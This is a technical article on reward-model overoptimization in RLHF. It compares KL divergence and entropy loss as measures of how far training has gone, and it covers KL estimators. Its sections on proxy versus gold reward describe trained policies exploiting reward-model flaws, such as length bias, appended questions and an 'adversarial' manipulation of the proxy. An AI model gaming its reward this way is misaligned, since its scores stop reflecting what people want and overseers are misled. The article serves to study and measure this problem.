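# KL divergence and entropy loss as measures of reward-model overoptimization

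## Reward-model overoptimization and two ways to gauge it

Reward-model overoptimization can occur when developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second model that stands in for human judgement. At first the scores and the answers improve together, but if training goes on long enough, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. To learn how far training can go before the answers get worse, researchers need to measure how far it has gone. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from those of the model it started as. Another candidate is the model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers and often falls during this kind of training.

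### Training on a learned score

A language model is called a *policy* when it is treated as a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt. The standard method for training a policy on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually begins with a model already fine-tuned on human-written examples of good responses. Such examples are expensive, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Developers therefore collect people's choices between responses.

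Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for summaries of posts on the website Reddit. They showed labelers a post with two summaries, asked which was better, and gathered about 65,000 such judgements. Then they took a language model, added an output that yields a single number, and trained it to give the higher number to the summary that the labeler had chosen. The rule behind this training is the Bradley–Terry model:

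P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for response A. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split among labelers. If A scores higher by 1, it predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 in A's favor raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions best fit the labelers' choices. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, and the zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

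Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's scores to improve the policy. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. This cycle repeats many times. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million responses through it.

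Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the score, so that the policy trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy, a fixed copy that is usually the policy as it stood before optimization. The coefficient β sets how much drift costs. If the trained policy gives some response ten times the probability that the reference policy gave it, that response loses 2.3β from its score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, presents the penalty as a way to mitigate overoptimization.

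Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to optimize, without changing the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Raising n increases the optimization pressure. The method is wasteful because every answer requires n samples, but it is simple and researchers like it for experiments. Both methods can lead to overoptimization.

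### Why the score and the quality part company

The score from the learned reward model is called the *proxy reward* because the model was trained on a limited number of comparisons, mostly between responses of a certain kind, and has some biases that labelers do not share. Stiennon and colleagues tested for these biases. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, about 76% of human judges preferred the improved version, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The smaller reward model gave the altered summary a higher score about two times in three.

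Flaws like that do little harm as long as few summaries end with a pointless question. But optimization makes any feature that raises the score more common, whether or not it improves the response, and the policy drifts toward responses unlike the ones the labelers compared. The reward model still scores these responses. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with increasing optimization pressure, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization, human preference diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. The summaries from an overoptimized policy were long and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

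Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, sort the possible causes using a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, the proxy is true quality plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects errors that happen to raise the score. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this slows the growth of true quality but cannot reverse it. The extremal kind can reverse it, for example when longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data and the policy learns to write at lengths where that no longer holds. The causal kind arises when length and quality merely share a cause, such as having more to say, so adding length alone doesn't improve quality. The adversarial kind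 requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, which Gao and colleagues thought was beyond the models they used. They expect the extremal kind to account for most of the fall in quality, though this is their interpretation and they did not test it separately. If they are right, that is a good reason to track the policy's distance from its starting point, because moving too far takes it out of the range where the reward model is reliable.

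Overoptimization differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts. This reward, however, only approximates what people want.

### Gold reward

To see when further optimization starts to reduce quality, a researcher needs a measure of true quality. Human judgement is the obvious choice, but collecting it is slow. The training comparisons in the summarization study took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Human judgements are also noisy. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Tracking quality through a whole training run requires estimating it at many points, with enough comparisons at each to average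 out the disagreement.

Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies on 90% of those labels and kept the other 10% for testing. The large model's score is the *gold reward*, and the point where it is highest is the *gold peak*. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly used a classifier of Amazon reviews as the labeler three years earlier. In other experiments, the gold reward is a human judgment or, in fields such as mathematics, a check against a known answer.

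In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the proxy and gold rewards diverge. They gave a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and applied best-of-n with a very small proxy reward model. Out of ten responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score varies erratically on single prompts, and its smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

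The pothole's gold reward was higher than the sponge's, which is a warning that the gold reward model can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to human judges. If the proxy and the gold model share a flaw, the gold reward will not fall when the policy exploits it, and will presumably peak later than a human judge's ratings would.

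### KL divergence and entropy

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is computed by sampling many responses from the trained policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

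Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the trained policy gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. The log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for B and −1.39 for A. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives a KL divergence of 0.83 nats.

Entropy measures how spread out the policy is, without reference to where it started. It is the average negative log-probability that the policy assigns to its own responses. A policy that chooses evenly among four responses has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39 nats. If training leaves it choosing evenly between two of them, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. *Entropy loss* is the initial entropy minus the current entropy, here 0.69 nats. These figures are per response. Many researchers instead report entropy per token (a word or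 a piece of one), and 0.5 nats per token comes to about 50 nats over a response of a hundred tokens.

The policy that swapped A for B has an entropy of 0.50 nats both before and after training, so its entropy loss is zero even though the KL divergence is large.

*Output diversity* is how much the text of sampled responses varies in wording or meaning. It is different from entropy, though people often use the term loosely as a synonym. A policy that splits its probability between "The answer is 12" and "It's 12" has some entropy but no diversity of meaning.

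The phrase "entropy loss" has a second meaning in software that is easily confused with a fall in entropy. In reinforcement learning, a "loss" is a quantity that training tries to reduce, and some programs add an entropy term to it to keep the policy varied. Stable-Baselines3's *Logger*, the documentation for a widely used reinforcement learning library, defines `entropy_loss` as the negative of the average policy entropy. Its sample output shows −1.06, which means that the policy's entropy at that moment is 1.06, not that entropy has fallen. The fall in entropy is the initial entropy plus the logged value, so if the run had begun at 1.50, the fall so far would be 0.44. The log's KL divergence value, `approx_kl`, can also mislead because it compares the policy just before and just after an update. It can stay small throughout a run that ends up very far from the reference policy.

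### Two open questions

The swap of A for B proves that KL divergence and entropy loss need not move together, but a toy case with two responses is weak evidence of whether they do when PPO trains a real language model. Researchers have sometimes treated limiting KL divergence as a way to limit entropy loss. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the KL penalty plays "the role of an entropy bonus", and Stiennon and colleagues described it as a guard against collapse to a single kind of output. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) argues against relying on this, because a policy can satisfy the usual RLHF objective by concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward responses while staying close to the reference policy in KL divergence. That argument concerns what the objective permits, and how often this happens has to be measured. Surveys tend to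 treat loss of variety and reward overoptimization as separate problems. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), for example, lists mode collapse (the extreme case of lost variety) and reward overoptimization as separate failures of RLHF.

The second question, raised in a 2022 forum discussion, is whether KL divergence or entropy loss better predicts the peak in gold reward. KL divergence is the more established measure, because Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against its square root in their scaling-law experiments. They caution against using it to compare optimization methods, and note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward and still have a large KL divergence. For entropy loss, it is uncertain whether overoptimization even lowers entropy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports on runs whose training objective included an entropy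 bonus. The bonus shrank in the stable runs and grew in the overoptimized ones, the opposite of what one would expect if entropy loss indicated overoptimization. That objective rewards entropy directly, so the result may not carry over to ordinary RLHF.

The answers matter because developers can't routinely measure the gold reward during a real training run. Human evaluation at every checkpoint is too slow and expensive, and a developer who had a better reward model would train on it. So developers stop or constrain runs using a substitute computed from the model's own probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a fixed target, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. Such a target is only useful if the gold reward peaks at a similar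 KL divergence across runs. If entropy loss locates the peak more reliably, developers have been limiting the wrong quantity, but either measure will work if the two rise in step.

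## How KL divergence and entropy loss are related mathematically

KL divergence and entropy loss rise by the same amount only if training does not change how unlikely the policy's responses are under the reference policy. KL divergence becomes larger than entropy loss if training moves the policy toward responses that were initially rare, and smaller if it concentrates the policy on responses that were already common. In the formulas below, the reference policy is the initial policy, and entropies are per response unless marked otherwise.

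### The identity

The *surprisal* of a response is its negative log-probability. A response with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.125 has a surprisal of 2.08. The log-ratio that KL divergence averages is a difference of two logarithms, so the average splits in two:

KL = E_π[log π(y)] − E_π[log π_ref(y)]

Here E_π means the average over responses sampled from the trained policy. The first term is the trained policy's entropy H(π) with its sign reversed. The second, together with its minus sign, is the mean surprisal of those responses under the reference policy, also known as the cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting the reference policy's entropy H(π_ref) gives

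KL = [H(π_ref) − H(π)] + [E_π[−log π_ref(y)] − H(π_ref)]

The first bracket is the entropy loss. The second, which we call the surprisal shift, is the mean surprisal of the new responses minus that of the reference policy's responses.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard identity cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence. In pretraining on text, the entropy term is the entropy of the data, which is fixed, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. In RLHF, the entropy term is that of the policy being trained, and all three quantities can change.

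Entropy can't fall below zero, so entropy loss can't exceed the initial entropy. KL divergence can exceed it, because its maximum is the surprisal of the response least likely under the reference policy. If a run's KL divergence exceeds the initial entropy, the run must have moved to responses that are, on average, less likely under the reference policy than the reference policy's own responses. The same is true if entropy has risen, because KL divergence is never negative and the surprisal shift must be at least as large as the rise in entropy.

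The two measures are equal whenever the surprisal shift is zero. The shift is always zero with a uniform reference policy, because every response has the same surprisal. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) uses this fact to turn a KL penalty into an entropy bonus, up to a constant. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reproduced overoptimization in a toy problem with only 10 or 20 possible answers and a uniform reference policy, so the KL axis of their plot also measures entropy loss. Language models are far from uniform. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a uniform policy over hundred-token responses has an entropy of about 1,080 nats, compared with 50 nats for a policy with an entropy of 0.5 nats per token.

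The identity also holds for the next-token distribution after any fixed prefix, but it need not hold for the figures in a training log. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), for example, distinguishes the entropy of whole responses from next-token entropy and tracks an average of the latter. Such averages are taken over each policy's own responses, which differ in content and length, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the first bracketed term.

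### A worked example with four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their surprisals are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 2.079 nats, and their probability-weighted average, the entropy, is 1.213 nats. The table compares four hypothetical trained policies with this reference policy.

| Trained policy | KL divergence | Entropy loss | Surprisal shift |
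|---|---|---|---|
| All probability on the first answer | 0.693 | 1.213 | −0.520 |
| All probability on the last answer | 2.079 | 1.213 | 0.866 |
| Reversed order (0.125, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.607 | 0 | 0.607 |
| Uniform (0.25 each) | 0.173 | −0.173 | 0.347 |

With the order reversed, weighting the four surprisals by the new probabilities gives a mean surprisal of 1.820 nats. Subtracting the policy's entropy of 1.213 nats leaves a KL divergence of 0.607 nats. Reordering the probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged, as did swapping A for B.

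The first two policies have each collapsed to a single answer, so their entropy loss is identical, but the collapse onto the rare answer has three times the KL divergence. The first and third policies are close in KL divergence, although the first has lost all its variety and the third has lost none. A KL target of 0.7 nats would permit both. The uniform policy has negative entropy loss because it has moved away from the reference policy by becoming more varied.

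Average entropy loss across prompts can also stay near zero while the policy changes a great deal on individual prompts, because an entropy gain on one prompt cancels a loss on another. KL divergence can't cancel this way because it is never negative on any prompt.

### The policy that KL-penalized training aims for

The four policies in the table are arbitrary. To find out which policies training should produce, start from its objective, the mean proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence. For a fixed prompt, this objective has an exact solution. With λ = 1/β, it is

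π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(λ r(y)) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this an exponentially tilted distribution. It multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

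*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. Take the logarithm of the formula above and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(λ) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* shows that minimizing KL divergence subject to a floor on mean reward also gives a tilted policy.

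Z cancels when two responses are compared, so the log-odds between them are the original log-odds plus λ times the difference in reward. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that with β = 0.001 and a reward gap of only 0.1, the odds of the better response are multiplied by more than 10^43. Responses with equal rewards keep their original odds at any β. An unlikely response with a higher reward overtakes a likely one once β falls below the reward gap divided by the gap in original log-probability. In a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, the switch should occur at β ≈ 0.132 by this formula, and the more likely response did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

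As β shrinks to zero, λ grows without limit and the tilted policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses. Korbak and colleagues show that this is the optimum of training without a KL penalty. If one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy always produces it. If several tie, the limiting policy divides probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities, and the KL divergence approaches the negative logarithm of their total reference probability. For example, if the reference policy answers a mathematics problem correctly a quarter of the time and responses are scored only as right or wrong, the KL divergence approaches log 4, or 1.39 nats, however many correct responses there are. The entropy loss depends on how varied the correct responses are compared with the whole set, and entropy could rise if the wrong responses were less varied than the correct ones.

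Commonly used KL penalties can make the optimal policy nearly deterministic. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that the penalty coefficient β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two responses and 80% of raters prefer one of them, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives that response 99.9999% of the time.

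This collapse comes from the objective, as Korbak and colleagues stress, so it happens even if the reward is perfect. A large entropy loss therefore does not prove overoptimization.

Slocum and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the KL penalty's double role. By the identity, subtracting β times the KL divergence means adding β times the policy's entropy and subtracting β times the mean surprisal of its responses. The first part rewards variety and the second rewards staying with what was already likely. Ziegler and colleagues' description of the penalty as an entropy bonus covers only the first. Slocum and colleagues give the two parts separate coefficients, α for entropy and β for surprisal, which changes the optimum to

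π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α equal to β gives the usual tilted policy, and raising α above β flattens the distribution. Setting β to 0 removes the reference policy and leaves the pure entropy objective of *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, whose optimum is a tilted uniform policy. That objective does not favor fluent text over strings that happen to score well.

### How the two measures grow

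Raising λ from zero traces a path of policies from the reference policy to the unpenalized optimum. One rule gives the slope of both measures along it. Increasing λ slightly changes each response's probability in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the current average. For any feature f of a response, it follows that

dE[f]/dλ = Cov(f, r)

with the average and covariance taken over the current policy's responses. Features that go with high reward become more common, at a rate equal to their covariance with it.

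For KL divergence, take the average log-ratio of the tilted policy to the reference policy, which is λE[r] − log Z. The derivative of log Z is E[r]. The derivative of λE[r] is E[r] + λ Var(r), because the covariance of the reward with itself is its variance. The two E[r] terms cancel:

dKL/dλ = λ Var(r)

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove this result for control policies in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, but the algebra is the same for language models. A variance is never negative, so KL divergence never falls as λ rises.

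For entropy, use the identity again: H equals the mean surprisal minus the KL divergence. By the covariance rule, mean surprisal changes at the rate −Cov(r, log π_ref), so

dH/dλ = −λ Var(r) − Cov(r, log π_ref)

The first term always pushes entropy down, while the second can push it up or down, depending on whether the reward favors responses that were already likely. *CE-GPPO* (2025) and *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) derive a corresponding rule for single policy updates, in which entropy falls when an update favors actions that are already likely and rises when it favors unlikely ones.

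Near the start, when λ is small, integrating from zero gives a KL divergence of about λ² Var(r)/2 and an entropy loss of about λ Cov(r, log π_ref). The KL divergence grows with the square of λ because it starts at its minimum, where its slope is zero. Entropy normally starts with a nonzero slope, so entropy loss grows in proportion to λ. The KL distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, also grows in proportion to λ, so early entropy loss should be roughly proportional to d rather than to the KL divergence.

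The four-answer example confirms this. The first answer has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. At λ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.00125 nats and the entropy loss is 0.0272. At λ = 0.2, they are 0.00498 and 0.0568. Doubling λ roughly quadruples the KL divergence but only roughly doubles d and the entropy loss.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses the same argument for reward. It reports that the proxy reward rose roughly linearly with d during RLHF, as expected if the reward changes linearly and the KL divergence quadratically. It infers that most RLHF training stays close enough to the start for the approximation to hold. This doesn't necessarily follow, because if the rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed, tilting raises their average without changing their variance, so the relation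 is exactly linear at any distance.

Extending that assumption to log-probability gives a formula that links the two measures directly. Suppose that reward and log π_ref are jointly normal over the reference policy's responses, with correlation ρ, and that the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of s nats. Then

entropy loss = d² + √2 · ρ · s · d

Since d² is the KL divergence, entropy loss is KL divergence plus a term linear in d. As a made-up example, suppose s = 10 and ρ = 0.2. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, the entropy loss is 3.8 nats, mostly from the linear term. At 8 nats, the two terms contribute equally, for a loss of 16 nats. Above that, the KL term is larger. If ρ is zero, the two measures are equal. They are also equal, even without normal distributions, if the reward is statistically independent of the reference policy's probabilities, because tilting then doesn't change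 the mean surprisal. The approximation must eventually fail as KL divergence grows, because entropy loss can't exceed the initial entropy.

If ρ is negative, entropy rises first. Suppose only the last of the four answers is rewarded, which starts at 12.5%. As λ grows, its probability catches up with the others and the distribution becomes more even. Entropy peaks at λ = 0.99, 0.068 nats above its starting value, with a KL divergence of 0.083. By λ = 1.75, entropy has returned to its starting value, but the KL divergence has reached 0.32. The policy then collapses onto the last answer, and the entropy loss approaches 1.213. Because the entropy loss is zero both at the start and at λ = 1.75, it can't distinguish the initial policy from one well on its way to collapse, whereas KL divergence can.

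A preference for length could produce this pattern in real models. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so longer responses tend to have lower probability. The rewards from a model that favors length would then covary negatively with log-probability, and entropy per response would tend to rise at first, even if entropy per token fell.

### Where gold reward peaks on this path

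The covariance rule also applies to gold reward. If g is the gold reward and r the proxy, then dE[g]/dλ = Cov(g, r). Gold reward rises as long as this covariance is positive, meaning that among the responses the policy currently produces, those with higher proxy reward tend to have higher gold reward. It peaks where the covariance crosses zero. Neither KL divergence nor entropy appears in this condition, so either can locate the peak only through regularities in how rewards and probabilities are distributed.

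In the four-answer problem, the KL divergence and entropy at which gold reward peaks depend on which answer is correct. Suppose the correct answer has a gold reward of 1 and the others have 0, while the proxy gives the correct answer 1 but mistakenly gives the last answer 2. If the second answer is correct, gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 0.212 nats, with entropy 0.057 nats above its starting value. If the first answer is correct, it peaks at a KL divergence of 0.069 nats, with entropy 0.053 nats below its starting value. The reference policy and the proxy's mistake are the same in both cases, yet a stopping rule based on either measure would need a different threshold for each. Problems this small don't show how consistent the peak is in a language model, where averaging over many prompts and responses may smooth out such differences.

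Zhu and colleagues show how a proxy might come to make such a mistake. They consider three answers, only the first of which has any value, and a preference dataset that compares the first with the second a thousand times but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third answer has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting reward model scores it infinitely far above the first, and the policy ends up giving the worthless third answer.

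Dong and colleagues show that if the learned score is never more than ε away from the true one, the policy tilted by the learned score lies within 2λε nats, in KL divergence, of the policy tilted by the true score. This guarantee weakens as λ grows. Neither KL divergence from the reference policy nor entropy loss is enough by itself to determine λ, because both also depend on how the rewards are spread.

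### How real training departs from the path

The identity is algebraic and holds for any two policies with finite KL divergence. The results about λ describe an ideal optimizer, which real training at best approximates.

The natural policy gradient can follow the path of tilted policies exactly. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, when the policy has a separate parameter for every action, each step multiplies an action's probability by an exponential of its estimated advantage. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes the result of many such steps as the initial policy times a single exponential of the accumulated values. If each action is a whole response with a fixed reward, this result is the tilted policy, with λ equal to the sum of the step sizes. KL divergence would then grow at first with the square of the number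 of steps, though experiments would have to confirm this in practice.

A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each response, so changing its weights to favor one response changes the probabilities of many others. Korbak and colleagues note that the model may be unable to represent the tilted policy. The usual algorithms also update the policy differently than tilting does. In the ordinary policy gradient that *CE-GPPO* analyzes, the update to each action is proportional to both its current probability and its advantage. Rare actions therefore change less than they would under tilting, which should weaken the early rise in entropy.

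Experiments confirm that training runs can leave the ideal path. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL divergence for a standard RLHF run and finds that the KL divergence overshoots, then shrinks as training converges. On the ideal path, KL divergence can't shrink as λ rises. A developer who stopped that run when it first reached a KL target might have stopped too early.

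On the ideal path, the reference policy, the reward and λ completely determine the entropy, but in actual training it also depends on optimizer settings. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, which, like PPO, limits how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability. Entropy collapsed with the default limits, but it rose during training when only the upper limit was loosened, from 0.2 to 0.28, which let rare but successful tokens gain more probability.

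## Measuring KL divergence, entropy and diversity on the same run

Because real training departs from the ideal path, researchers have to estimate KL divergence and entropy from responses sampled at checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training), and they can measure output diversity on the same responses. All three measures depend on sampling choices such as temperature and response length, so a careless set-up can make two of them seem to agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to the policy.

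### Sampling and scoring the responses

A researcher first chooses a set of prompts, preferably ones left out of training, and fixes the sampling temperature and maximum response length for the whole run. Every checkpoint, including the initial policy, then generates several responses to each prompt. The researcher runs each response through both the checkpoint that produced it and the reference policy, and records the log-probability each model gives every token. Lambert gives short code for this step in *Regularization*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook. The code adds up the token log-probabilities under each model, and the difference between the two sums is the log-ratio that KL divergence averages.

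The resulting average has two sources of error, because both the prompts and the responses are samples. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the two errors separately, and collecting more responses per prompt does not shrink the bound on the error from the prompts. Suppose the KL divergence varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 5 nats, and the log-ratios for a single prompt vary with a standard deviation of 8. With 100 prompts and 10 responses to each, the standard error of the average is 0.56 nats. Collecting 100 responses to each prompt only lowers it to 0.51, whereas spreading 1,000 responses over 1,000 prompts lowers it to 0.30. A researcher who has 10 responses to each of 100 prompts but treats all 1,000 as independent will also get 0.30, which is much too small. The simplest remedy is to average within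 each prompt first and compute the standard error from those averages.

The log-probabilities have to describe the same distribution that the responses were sampled from. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for one common estimator, the result no longer estimates either direction of KL divergence if the tokens came from another source. A mismatch in sampling temperature can cause this error. The software divides a model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so temperatures below 1 make likely tokens even likelier. Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens 50% each and the trained policy gives them 80% and 20%. The KL divergence and the entropy loss are both 0.19 nats. If the researcher samples at a temperature of 0.5 but scores at 1, the likelier token appears 94% of the time and both estimates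 come out at 0.39 nats.

Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, creates a similar mismatch. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and evaluated them with top-p set to 0.7. Diversity measured on those responses would describe a narrower distribution than the paper's policy entropy does.

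A response that reaches the length limit contributes only the divergence and entropy accumulated up to that point. If training makes responses longer, more of them hit the limit, and totals per response flatten out even though the policy is still changing. Xu and colleagues set the limit at 3,000 tokens for one model and 8,000 for another, while Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, set it at 1,024. Researchers can check whether truncation is affecting the totals by reporting the share of truncated responses at each checkpoint.

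### Estimating KL divergence

KL divergence depends on which policy's responses the log-ratio is averaged over. Studies of overoptimization use responses from the trained policy, which gives what Lambert calls the reverse KL. It becomes large when the trained policy often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The other direction averages over responses from the reference policy and becomes large when the trained policy rarely gives responses that the reference policy often gives. In the earlier four-answer example, the policy that collapsed onto the first answer has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite because the collapsed policy gives zero probability to answers that the reference policy still produces. Lambert also describes research in which forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracks the KL divergence in this other direction,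 so figures from that work are not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' results.

As with entropy, the unit of KL divergence matters. The scaling laws use the sum over a response's tokens, but some software reports the mean per token. A total divergence of 20 nats is 0.2 nats per token if responses have 100 tokens and 0.1 if they have 200.

The average log-ratio is the simplest of three estimators that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared. With r = π_ref/π, evaluated on samples from the trained policy, they are

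k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The first, k1, is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples is the true KL divergence. But it is noisy, and because single log-ratios can be negative, a small sample can produce a negative estimate even though KL divergence is never negative. The second, k2, is never negative and is usually less noisy when the policies are close, but it is somewhat biased. The third, k3, adds r − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero, so k3 is also unbiased, and it tends to cancel part of the noise when the policies are close. k3 can never be negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

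Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with the same variance and different means. The first two rows of the table are his results, and the third comes from the same calculation on distributions further apart. Spread is the standard deviation of a single sample's estimate divided by the true KL divergence.

| True KL (nats) | k1 spread | k2 spread | k2 bias | k3 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
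| 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 | 0.2% | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 25% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 4.7 | 500% | 2,200 |

At 0.5 nats, Schulman judged k3 strictly better than k2, and k3 also beats k1. In this example, however, k3 loses its advantage over k1 at about 0.63 nats and is useless by 10 nats. Its r term still averages 1, but almost all of that average comes from samples so rare that a batch of a few thousand will probably contain none. Without them, the estimate is about 9 nats instead of 10, with a deceptively small error bar.

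Researchers disagree about whether k3 is less noisy than k1. Shah and colleagues say it is, while Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, show that it has no guaranteed advantage and report that its variance can be unbounded. They may differ partly because Shah and colleagues apply k3 to each token and add up the results, whereas Amini and colleagues define it on whole responses. If 10 nats of divergence were divided evenly over 100 independent tokens, each like Schulman's normal example, the spread of summed k3 would be 0.15, a third of k1's. Real divergence is unlikely to be so even, and a few tokens with extreme ratios could eliminate the gain.

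Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator. To score a response, each model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position, but k1 uses only the probabilities of the tokens the policy chose. The new estimator computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position and adds these up over the response. Amini and colleagues prove that it is unbiased, never noisier than k1 and never negative. When they estimated the KL divergence between a GPT-2 model and a version fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, it gave the most stable estimates of all the methods they tried. It needs the full distributions, so researchers can't compute it later from logs that hold only the chosen tokens' log-probabilities.

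An estimator that measures KL divergence well can still fail as a training penalty. Shah and colleagues show that k1, when added directly to the loss, has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without constraining the policy. Of the four arrangements they studied (k1 or k3, in the reward or in the loss), only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient. Two runs with the same nominal β may therefore drift by very different amounts, and anyone comparing them should use the same estimator to measure both, regardless of the penalty each run used.

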